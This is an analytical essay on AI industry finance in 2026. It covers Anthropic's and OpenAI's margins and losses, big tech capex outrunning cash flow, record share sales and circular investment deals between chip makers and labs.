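Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly inference. If a customer pays $100 and answering their requests costs $30, the gross margin is 70%. A lab with $10 billion in revenue at that margin has $7 billion left. If it then spends $9 billion on research, salaries and marketing, it loses $2 billion. If its revenue doubled while that spending stayed at $9 billion, it would have $14 billion left after serving customers and make a $5 billion profit. However, labs have raised research spending as revenue grew.

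Galileo Research (2026) cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the economics of chips and AI, that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% while annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. The third-quarter results allow a rough check of this estimate. Sacra calculates that revenue was 1.72 times compute and infrastructure expense, so those costs took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. At a 70% margin, inference for customers would take 30 of those cents, leaving 28 for research and other uses, or nearly half of the compute bill. That is below Epoch AI's 60% estimate of the research share in 2025, as one would expect after a year of very fast sales growth.

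The two labs are in very different positions overall:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | About $10.9 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | About $2.09 |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but a loss in the third, because of expensive short-term compute and $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. Nolan reports that its adjusted operating margin, which also excludes pay in shares, was minus 13% in the first quarter, 19% in the second and 15% in the third.

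Headlines have reported much larger losses. Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, but Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge. For the first nine months of 2026, Sacra gives a net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was the same kind of charge. The operating loss for those nine months was $1.26 billion. The charges arose because Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. When its shares became more valuable, the amount it owed noteholders rose too, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

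OpenAI's losses are operating losses, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that the company "remains far off from profitability". Research accounts for only part of these losses. If OpenAI is on course to spend its planned $50 billion on compute in 2026 and half goes to research, research compute costs about $6 billion a quarter. Without that spending, OpenAI would still have a quarterly loss of nearly $5 billion. Salaries and the cost of serving free ChatGPT users probably account for much of the rest.

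According to Galileo Research, forecasts leaked to the Wall Street Journal before either company's planned listing had Anthropic becoming profitable in 2028 or 2029 and OpenAI generating no free cash flow until after 2030. They also had OpenAI's training costs reaching $121 billion in 2028, about four times Anthropic's peak. Anthropic has already passed its 2026 revenue target of $26 billion, with $33 billion of revenue in nine months. But it warns in its filing that it expects losses to continue as it invests.

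The same leaked figures showed both labs close to break-even excluding training costs. Even so, a lab short of money probably couldn't stop training and rely on its existing models for long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). If only one lab stopped training, it would look very profitable for a few quarters and then lose its customers to rivals with newer models. If every lab ran short of money at once, they would keep customers on older models for longer, and cutting research would be much safer.

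### Will the customers keep paying?

Some of this spending may be experimental. Companies that fear falling behind can approve large AI budgets without knowing what they'll get for the money, but finance departments eventually ask what it is buying. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes business customers as Anthropic's greatest strength and a possible weak point if they rebel against the cost. The chief financial officer of Fireblocks, a digital-asset company, told Axios, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because a competitor could leap ahead at any time.

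Experiments usually start small, however, and PitchBook counted more than a thousand Anthropic customers paying over $1 million a year by June. Revenue also rose by 47% in the quarter after the Axios article. So far, customers' ability to switch has hurt prices more than total spending. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion overall. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, which puts that smaller share at risk too.

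Some AI labs' customers may be spending investors' money. A start-up that sells a coding tool may charge its users $80 for work that requires $100 in fees to a lab, and cover the difference with venture capital. The lab records $100 of revenue, but $20 of it comes from the start-up's investors. If investors lost interest in AI, the lab would lose that $20 at the same time as its own funding. In *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) discusses a forecast that 80–90% of current AI ventures will fade within three to five years.

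In this example, the other $80 comes from people who wanted the tool, and many of them would presumably buy it from someone else if the start-up failed. Nobody outside the labs knows how much revenue depends on investors in this way. Even if all the revenue from Anthropic's five largest customers depended on investors, which is very unlikely, three-quarters of its revenue would be left.

The most serious doubt is about growth. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's revenue appears to have stalled in November. Azhar thinks Anthropic can become reliably profitable but says the filing doesn't settle whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the compute it has promised to buy. Its commitments through 2030 are consistent with a bill that grows by about half each year, and revenue growing at the same rate would keep pace. That rate isn't extreme by recent standards, since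 Anthropic grew by nearly as much in a single quarter, though from a much smaller base than it will have in 2029.

People who predicted an early plateau have done badly so far. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two labs reached $100 billion in July. Across all the forecasts he scored, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. OpenAI's missed fourth-quarter target fits the finding about company leaders, while Anthropic's record shows the opposite.

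This is decent evidence against assuming that slow adoption must keep revenue low, but weaker evidence about when growth will end. The forecasts were not independent, and a single surprise, such as how much companies would pay for coding agents, could explain most of the error on revenue. Anthropic also counts marketplace sales in full, which makes the combined total larger than it would be under OpenAI's method.

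If Anthropic's revenue leveled off at $68 billion, the lab would not run out of money straight away. Its inference costs would probably level off too, at about $20 billion a year, assuming half of its compute serves customers. But if spending on research compute, which makes up the other $20 billion, doubled every year, it would reach $80 billion in two years and bring total compute costs to $100 billion. Anthropic would then need at least $32 billion a year from sources other than its customers, before paying any salaries.

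## How long can the largest technology companies pay from their own profits?

Google's search and advertising businesses and YouTube made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in a year. Labs inside large technology companies can draw on profits like these, so they don't have to persuade outside investors before each bigger training run. But the companies now spend as much as they bring in. In the same quarter, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in.

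### Where the profits come from

Most of these companies' money comes from products older than ChatGPT. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion third-quarter revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Amazon (2026) reported operating profit of $10.3 billion from its retail segments and $17.8 billion from Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Microsoft sells office software, Windows and cloud services. Google earns money from search advertisements whether or not the advertisers use AI.

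Managers can fund a lab from the company's profits without requiring it to earn anything. Google Services (search, YouTube and other advertising) and Google Cloud together made $50.3 billion in the third quarter, based on the segment profits reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Alphabet as a whole made $40.6 billion. The $9.7 billion difference went to small ventures and central costs, including the development of Alphabet's general AI models.

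Cloud income depends more on AI every quarter. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, largely because of demand for AI. In December 2026, S&P Global analysts counted $2.5 trillion in future purchases that customers had promised to Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 40% of this, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If those two labs ran short of money, the cloud companies would lose some of the income that was supposed to make them independent of AI's success. Advertising and office software are much safer sources of income.

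### Has spending overtaken cash flow?

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the quarterly operating cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their capital spending, meaning what they paid for property and equipment. It fitted exponential trends to figures from their filings for the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would reach the level of operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

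Lines that grow at such different rates meet quickly. Suppose capex equals 85% of operating cash flow. Each year the ratio rises by a factor of 1.70/1.23, or 1.38, so the time until it reaches 100% is:

> ln(1/0.85) ÷ ln(1.70/1.23) = 0.163 ÷ 0.324 ≈ 0.5 years

If the trends continued past the crossing, the companies would need savings or outside money to cover about 28% of their capex one year later and nearly half of it two years later.

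The latest figures come from the companies' releases and press coverage of them. Amazon's plan for the year is from D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), and Alphabet's is from Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). The Meta figures are from 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026). Microsoft's planned capex is from 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), and its cash flows are from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

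| Company | Planned capex for 2026 | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Period of the cash flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $168.3 billion | –$42.4 billion | Year to September 2026 |
| Alphabet | About $200 billion | $42.3 billion | –$9.1 billion | Third quarter |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $32.8 billion | –$2.1 billion | Third quarter |
| Microsoft | About $175 billion (year to June 2027, with some leased equipment) | $58 billion | $18.6 billion | Third quarter |

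Oracle's capex overtook its operating cash flow earlier, reaching 174% of it in the financial year to May 2026, up from 47% four years before, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

The largest technology companies' combined free cash flow has very probably turned negative. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had free cash flow of $7.4 billion in the third quarter, while Amazon's capex was $75.9 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). To keep the four companies' total from going negative, Amazon would have needed at least $68.5 billion of operating cash flow that quarter, or about 40% of what it generated in the whole year. If Amazon's operating cash flow was instead average for the year, the four companies were about $26 billion short, before counting Oracle.

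Some of that shortfall is due to timing. Rijo reports that changes in items such as unpaid invoices, tax and inventory reduced Alphabet's cash flow by $17.4 billion in the quarter. Without those changes, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been positive. The inventory probably includes AI chips that Alphabet is building to sell, in which case some of the cash will come back. But even if all $17.4 billion came back, the four companies would still be about $9 billion short.

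Epoch AI's forecast was accurate for the group as a whole but too optimistic about Alphabet and Meta. It projected that Alphabet's free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's followed in the third, for the first time since the company's 2012 stock-market listing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026). One or two bad quarters don't establish a change in the trend, though. Epoch AI warns that its dates shift by a quarter or so depending on the starting point and the treatment of seasonal sales, and that it doesn't model how AI spending will affect future income.

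Microsoft's free cash flow could stay positive for a long time. Its total capex grew 30% in a year and its operating cash flow grew 29%. If those rates lasted, capex would rise only slowly as a share of operating cash flow. But Microsoft's cash payments for equipment have recently grown faster than its total capex, partly because it is leasing less.

### What analysts expect through 2028

Forecasts have moved towards a longer shortfall. S&P Global's December figures, which combine many stock analysts' estimates, show the five companies' capex exceeding their operating cash flow over the 2026, 2027 and 2028 financial years combined. After the October results, analysts added $189 billion to their capex forecasts for those years but only $102 billion to their forecasts of operating cash flow. They now expect $5.8 trillion of capex between 2026 and 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence*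 (2026), published in September, had forecast $5.3 trillion for the same period, compared with $1.1 trillion over the previous five years.

Analysts expect the largest technology companies to have combined net debt (borrowing minus cash in hand) of $311 billion in the 2027 financial year and $285 billion in 2028. The 2028 forecast had doubled since August, but it is well under half of the group's annual operating cash flow. If these forecasts are right, the companies will use up their spare cash and borrow a moderate amount, and their net debt will then level off.

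That levelling off relies on AI revenue. Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research compared spending with the cash from the companies' underlying businesses and found a much larger shortfall. He estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than those businesses generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). His spending figure already looks low, because the four companies plan to spend about $735 billion in 2026 alone and Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion in 2027.

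All five companies can remain profitable while this happens, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life. If a company pays $6 billion for servers that last six years, its cash falls by $6 billion at once but its yearly profit falls by only $1 billion. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter while spending $51.4 billion on new equipment, so it has yet to deduct most of that cost from its profits.

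A growing share of spending also goes on equipment that wears out quickly. FactSet (2026) expects computing hardware to make up about 60% of the five companies' capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022, with most of the rest going on buildings and other longer-lived assets. At Microsoft, short-lived assets made up about 75% of capex in the latest quarter. A company can stop adding data centres when money is tight, but it will need a growing part of its spending just to replace old chips.

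### What the companies did when cash ran short

Alphabet stopped buying back shares and began selling new ones. Buybacks return spare cash to shareholders, so stopping them saves money without cutting spending on the business. In June 2026, Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion in equity, which FactSet calls the largest such transaction by a listed company. Of this, $44.75 billion is for general purposes, including capital spending on AI, and includes $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet is to raise the other $40 billion by selling shares gradually, mainly to cover tax due when employees receive shares.

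In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes. The total was more than four times its cash shortfall. Alphabet needed the extra cash because meeting its 2026 plan would take another $63–73 billion of capital spending in the fourth quarter.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading in response to the results, which took over $280 billion off its market value, although slower growth in search also contributed. The company still kept its capex plans for 2026 and 2027.

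Meta looked for savings outside AI. Its June headcount still included about 8,000 people affected by job cuts in May, according to its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). It has also prepared shareholders for much larger fundraising. In a filing, Meta said it may need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years and discussed issuing stock, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

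Amazon borrowed, kept its 2026 plan and told investors to expect "significantly" higher spending in 2027. Microsoft had less need to change anything. Its *FY27 Q1* release shows that it still returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks in the quarter. At that rate, ending those payments would free about $41 billion a year, enough to fund a lab with Anthropic's current compute bill.

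The four companies first responded by reducing payments to shareholders, cutting staff and raising outside money. None responded by cutting AI investment. Borrowing grew fastest. FactSet finds that new debt rose from 9% of the five companies' capital spending in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months before June 2026.

The companies have also made it harder to stop spending. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031. If AI disappointed, Alphabet would have to honour or renegotiate some of those contracts before it could save much.

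### Why managers keep spending

At Meta and Alphabet, outside shareholders can't overrule the founders or replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, though he owns a far smaller part of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held about half the votes at Alphabet through a similar arrangement. Investors who object can sell their shares, which lowers the share price and makes issuing new shares a more expensive way to raise money.

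Founder control can't be the whole explanation, since Amazon has the largest capex plan of the five and nobody holds a majority of its votes. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the spending to make money. He told investors that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon could install capacity, and forecast growth of more than 40% at AWS in both 2027 and 2028. The forecast isn't outlandish, since AWS grew 39% in the third quarter and kept 39 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit.

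For Alphabet, the greater worry may be its existing business. People who ask a chatbot a question may not run a search, and then they don't see the ads on the results page. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told clients that investors feared "AI cannibalizing the franchise". Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, argues that AI is helping search and that the number of queries is growing at its fastest rate in five years. On either view, it would be dangerous for Google to save money by giving up on AI.

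Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, explains the total as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Falling behind in AI could destroy a large firm, he argues, while investing too much only costs it money. Some made-up profits for one of two rival firms show how this works:

| | Rival holds back | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | $10 billion | $0 |
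| **Firm invests** | $12 billion | $6 billion |

The firm earns more by investing, whether the rival holds back ($12 billion against $10 billion) or invests ($6 billion against $0). The same is true for the rival, so both invest and earn $6 billion each, when they could have earned $10 billion each if both had held back.

This account explains why spending can continue even when managers suspect that the industry is building too much. But the result depends on the payoffs. If the race became so expensive that two investing firms each lost $2 billion, a firm facing an investing rival would do better to hold back and earn nothing. The zero in the table also assumes that the rival's AI would take the firm's customers fairly soon. A manager who thought this would take thirty years might expect to earn $8 billion by holding back, and would then not match the rival's spending. So the dilemma can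 sustain investment without current adoption, but only if managers believe that a lot of adoption is coming.

Goswami's argument also relies on these companies paying from their own profits. In July, he wrote that Google and Meta were funding AI infrastructure entirely from operating cash flow, but Alphabet had arranged its share sale in June. His distinction between companies with profitable older businesses and labs without them still holds, because if Alphabet's investment in AI failed, its shareholders would lose heavily but the company would still have a profitable search business.

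The companies' behaviour so far fits both Jassy's optimism and Goswami's trap, because every company would invest in either case. If one company stopped, the others' decisions about whether to follow would make the two explanations easier to tell apart.

### Reality Labs as a precedent

Meta has already paid for one technology through years of low adoption. Reality Labs, its division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, made an operating loss of $10.2 billion in 2021, according to Meta's annual reports. The loss grew every year to reach $19.2 billion in 2025, for a five-year total of about $77 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the division lost $4.1 billion on revenue of $443 million.

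Investors objected early to Meta's spending on Reality Labs, and the company's share price fell by more than two-thirds between its 2021 peak and November 2022, when it announced 11,000 job cuts. Meta became more disciplined about spending in the rest of the business, but the Reality Labs loss rose again in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The cuts to Reality Labs came later and were fairly mild. In January 2026, Meta laid off about a tenth of the division's staff and shifted its focus from virtual worlds towards glasses and other wearables. It now expects the division to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, a reduction of roughly a fifth. When it made the cuts, Meta had a more urgent use for the money in AI, and this may have been a bigger reason for them than disappointment with headsets.

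The precedent is encouraging for a lab with a rich parent. One company bore a yearly loss of $18–19 billion with very little revenue in return, and after five years it was still paying most of that amount. The loss is close to the research half, $20 billion, of the yardstick bill, which is Anthropic's $40 billion of annualised compute spending.

The Reality Labs example is much less encouraging about growth in spending. Its loss grew by about 17% a year between 2021 and 2025, more slowly than Meta's advertising revenue is growing now. In the yardstick's slower case, a lab's bill doubles every year. If the Reality Labs loss had doubled every year from 2021, it would have reached $163 billion in 2025, more than Meta's entire operating cash flow. Meta's shareholders may also be less patient a second time. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* calls Reality Labs a "scarring" misuse of capital and links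 it to investors' doubts about Meta's AI plans.

### How much could the older businesses carry?

Suppose AI brought these companies no new revenue, and they could spend only what their other businesses earned. A cautious estimate of those earnings excludes AWS and Google Cloud, although both had plenty of ordinary customers before the AI boom. It also subtracts Azure's profit from Microsoft's, assuming Azure is about as profitable as AWS. Meta's figure excludes a one-off $9.9 billion legal settlement. Depreciation has already been deducted from operating profit, which leaves some money for replacing old equipment.

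The table compares annual after-tax profits with a research bill that starts at $20 billion and doubles every year. The profit figures are third-quarter profits multiplied by four, less 20% for tax.

| Company | Business counted | Yearly profit after tax | Years until the research bill exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google Services | $125 billion | 2.6 |
| Microsoft | Everything except Azure | $106 billion | 2.4 |
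| Meta | Apps and advertising | $86 billion | 2.1 |
| Amazon | Retail and advertising | $33 billion | 0.7 |

The total is about $350 billion a year, a little under half of what the four companies plan to spend on capex in 2026. A great deal of construction would have to stop. But the total is almost nine times the yardstick's current $40 billion. It would cover the $160 billion bill after two years of doubling, though only about half of the $640 billion bill after two years of quadrupling.

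Those comparisons are for one lab, and rivals are unlikely to share one. If each of the four companies funded its own lab with a $20 billion research bill, the combined $80 billion would exceed the pool in about two years if it doubled annually, or in about one year if it quadrupled. The companies would also have to stop all dividends and buybacks. Founders with a majority of votes could impose that more easily than Jassy or Microsoft's Satya Nadella could.

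Google DeepMind looks the safest of the in-house labs because its parent is the richest, designs its own AI chips and has a search business to defend. The main danger is that chatbots reduce search profits and AI fails to make up the loss. Meta's lab would probably survive for as long as Zuckerberg wanted it to, especially if he moved more money to it from Reality Labs. Microsoft could afford its own frontier lab, but it might prefer to buy models from others and keep paying its shareholders. Amazon would struggle to fund one from retail and advertising alone, and would also need AWS's ordinary cloud profits.

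OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them. In this scenario, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would need most of their spare cash for their own labs just as OpenAI and Anthropic were asking them for more.

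## Why do shareholders fund labs that lose money, and how much of that money is circular?

In November 2026, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion by selling less than 8% of the company. That would pay its current compute bill of about $40 billion a year for almost three years. Investors agreed to this price shortly after Anthropic reported a quarterly operating loss.

### The largest share sales

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have announced large share sales totaling about $420 billion since March 2025. The valuations below are the share price multiplied by the number of shares, including the new ones.

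| Date | Lab | New money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | About $230 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11–15 billion of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |
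| November 2026 | Anthropic (stock-market listing) | $117.6 billion | $1.5 trillion |

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led OpenAI's 2025 round. In OpenAI's March 2026 round, Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. The hedge fund Coatue and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, led Anthropic's February round. Investors in xAI included Fidelity, Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign fund. SpaceX then bought xAI with its own shares and listed on the stock market in June.

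Anthropic's listing broke SpaceX's record for the largest debut, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). The price of $83 a share was above the initial range of $70 to $78 given in The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies that make chips or rent out computing power: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).

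Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, so it now has roughly $249 billion before fees. With no revenue, that money would last about 2.4 years if its compute bill doubled every year, or about 1.6 years if the bill quadrupled every year. These estimates exclude salaries, but Anthropic's revenue currently covers nearly all its costs, so losing access to the stock market would take a long time to hurt it.

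OpenAI has found it much harder to raise money this autumn. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It then cut both figures and gave investors more time to commit. It had raised about $11 billion at the first closing, though *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cites a CNBC figure of $15 billion. OpenAI has also moved its own stock market listing to the first half of 2027.

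### The arithmetic of a long shot

Suppose an investor pays $50 billion for 5% of a lab, which values the whole lab at $1 trillion. If the lab becomes worth $10 trillion, the stake will be worth $500 billion. If the lab fails, the stake will be worth nothing. The investor breaks even on average if the chance of success is 10%:

> 10% × 5% × $10 trillion = $50 billion

So an investor can expect the lab to fail and still think the price is fair. By the same calculation, Anthropic would need a 15% chance of reaching a $10 trillion valuation to justify its listing price.

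The break-even chance rises to 12.5% if the lab later sells more shares and the investor's 5% stake shrinks to 4%. Without that dilution, it falls to about 8% if a failed lab would still be worth $200 billion as a software company.

Waiting matters much more. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere needs a better chance of success the longer the payoff takes:

| Years until the lab is worth $10 trillion | Chance of success needed to break even |
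|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | Over 100%, so no chance is high enough |

If investors paid 25 times its profits, a company worth $10 trillion would need to earn about $400 billion a year. That is a little more than Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together earn after tax from their older businesses. Profits that large would probably require very wide use of AI, so the bet still depends on adoption, but at a later date.

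Many investors expect those profits sooner than the thirty years that a strict reading of the normal-technology view might suggest. An investor who was sure of a thirty-year wait should turn the deal down, but slow adoption today deters investors only if it persuades them that adoption will stay slow.

Current sales therefore matter mainly as evidence of the lab's chance of success. If a strong quarter raises an investor's estimate of that chance from 10% to 12%, the stake becomes worth $10 billion more, far more than 5% of any profit the lab made that quarter. A model that could do a researcher's job might have the same effect before anyone had paid for it. If the estimate fell from 10% to 5%, the stake would lose half its value even if the lab's revenue hadn't changed.

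Some buyers plan to sell their shares to someone more optimistic, so they don't need the lab to reach $10 trillion. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026. The share price rose somewhat less because the company had issued new shares, but a February investor still made a very large paper profit in nine months. These buyers can keep labs funded for a while even if the long-run bet is bad.

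### Do investors in the end want only profit?

Sceptics think this account overstates investors' patience. They argue that investors value growth only as a sign of later profit. A normal software company can lose money while it grows because each extra copy of its product costs almost nothing, so enough sales will eventually cover its fixed costs. A lab has to pay for compute every time someone uses its product and train a new model every few months. Sceptics expect investors to notice this difference and demand profits, which would force labs to cut research.

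In 2025, critics of the AI 2027 scenario also questioned the scale of spending it projected. The scenario had OpenAI spending $183 billion on research and development in 2028, more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists worldwide had put into business software in 2024. Some of them predicted that OpenAI would never again raise as much as the $40 billion it had just raised, but a year later it raised three times that amount.

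The sums were too big for venture capital, but the labs found larger sources of money. Amazon and Nvidia alone promised OpenAI $80 billion. The US stock market is larger still, at more than $60 trillion, so Anthropic's entire share sale came to at most about 0.2% of its value.

Recent months have given the sceptics' main claim more support. Investors bought more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell, and its operating loss in the third quarter was about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. They hesitated over OpenAI, which lost more than a dollar per dollar of revenue. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites the Financial Times' figure of $13.5 billion for OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss, higher than the $10.9 billion reported earlier. Investors complained about how fast OpenAI was spending and how little of its accounts they could see. One investor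 with shares in both labs said OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO.

Still, the people who did buy OpenAI's shares valued it only 17% below Anthropic. Current profits can't explain a price of $1.25 trillion for a company with losses like these. Most likely, investors will pay for distant profits but want signs that a lab is moving towards them, and they become choosier when shares in a better-looking lab are available.

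The general market mood may also have contributed. Landymore describes a broad fall in AI shares in late November, and Faisal says people had first expected Anthropic to list at $2 trillion.

*Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post that collects signs of an AI bubble, relays the sharper worry that OpenAI can pay for the compute it has ordered only by raising more money, and can raise more only if each round values it higher than the last. OpenAI's valuation rose by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in each of the four steps from early 2024 to spring 2026, and by a factor of about 1.5 in November.

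A lab can raise money despite that slowdown, because it doesn't strictly need a rising valuation. To raise $50 billion at $1.25 trillion, OpenAI has to sell 4% of itself. If its valuation halved, it would have to sell 8%, which existing shareholders would dislike but could bear. A falling price could, however, scare off buyers altogether or drive away staff paid mostly in shares.

### How money goes round in a circle

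Many of the largest buyers of lab shares also sell to the labs. Critics suspect that such circular deals create sales out of nothing, and a simple example shows how far that is true.

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends $8 billion of that money on the company's chips. At a gross margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's, those chips cost the company $2 billion to make.

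| Step | Chip maker's cash |
|---|---|
| Buys shares in the lab | –$10 billion |
| Receives payment for chips | +$8 billion |
| Pays to make the chips | –$2 billion |
| **Net** | **–$4 billion** |

The chip maker ends up with $10 billion of shares for $4 billion in cash, and the lab gets $2 billion in cash and chips priced at $8 billion. The result would have been the same if the chip maker had traded the chips and $2 billion for the shares. In effect, the lab pays for its chips with shares, and the chip maker accepts a lower cash price because it gets a stake in the lab. If the shares turn out to be worth only $4 billion, the chip maker has sold its chips at cost.

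The lab gets real chips that it might not have been able to afford otherwise. But the loop creates no cash, so the $4 billion has to come from the chip maker's savings or its profits on other customers. In the latter case, the deal moves money from, say, Meta's chip purchases to OpenAI's training runs.

The net cost of $4 billion also depends on the investment producing a sale the chip maker would not otherwise have made. If the lab would have bought the chips anyway with other investors' money, the investment adds no sales and costs the full $10 billion. The same is true in a shortage, when the chip maker could have sold those chips to someone else for $8 billion. Chips have been scarce for most of 2026, so suppliers have probably been giving up nearly the full value of what they invest. That makes their investments a more serious bet on the labs, and less of a trick to raise sales, than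 the example implies.

Only part of a lab's spending can be circular. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of a data centre's total cost, which leaves 40% for buildings, power equipment and operations. Their suppliers rarely accept a lab's shares as payment.

### Nvidia and AMD with OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. That would be $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt costs to build. The letter wasn't binding, and two months later Nvidia warned its shareholders that the two companies might never reach a final agreement.

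Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI stalled over the winter. Nvidia instead promised $30 billion in OpenAI's next funding round, $70 billion less than the original headline figure. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the full $100 billion investment probably would not happen.

In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival, offered OpenAI a stake in AMD rather than buying one in OpenAI. It gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns these rights in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600.

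At $600, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt that OpenAI had installed. That would be a rebate of about 40% on the cost of building the data centres. AMD would provide the rebate entirely in shares, reducing its other shareholders' stakes in the company, and OpenAI could exercise the warrants and sell the shares to the public for cash.

This arrangement can bring in new outside money, because the buyers of those AMD shares might never have invested in OpenAI directly. However, the rebate shrinks if enthusiasm for AI fades, since AMD's share price would then miss its targets. OpenAI also has to order the chips before it gets the shares, so the warrants don't help it pay for the first ones.

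### Microsoft and Amazon with OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually promised $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.6 billion by September 2025. Part of this was credit for Microsoft's own cloud, which is circular because OpenAI could spend it only at Microsoft. For years, OpenAI also had to rent its compute from Microsoft.

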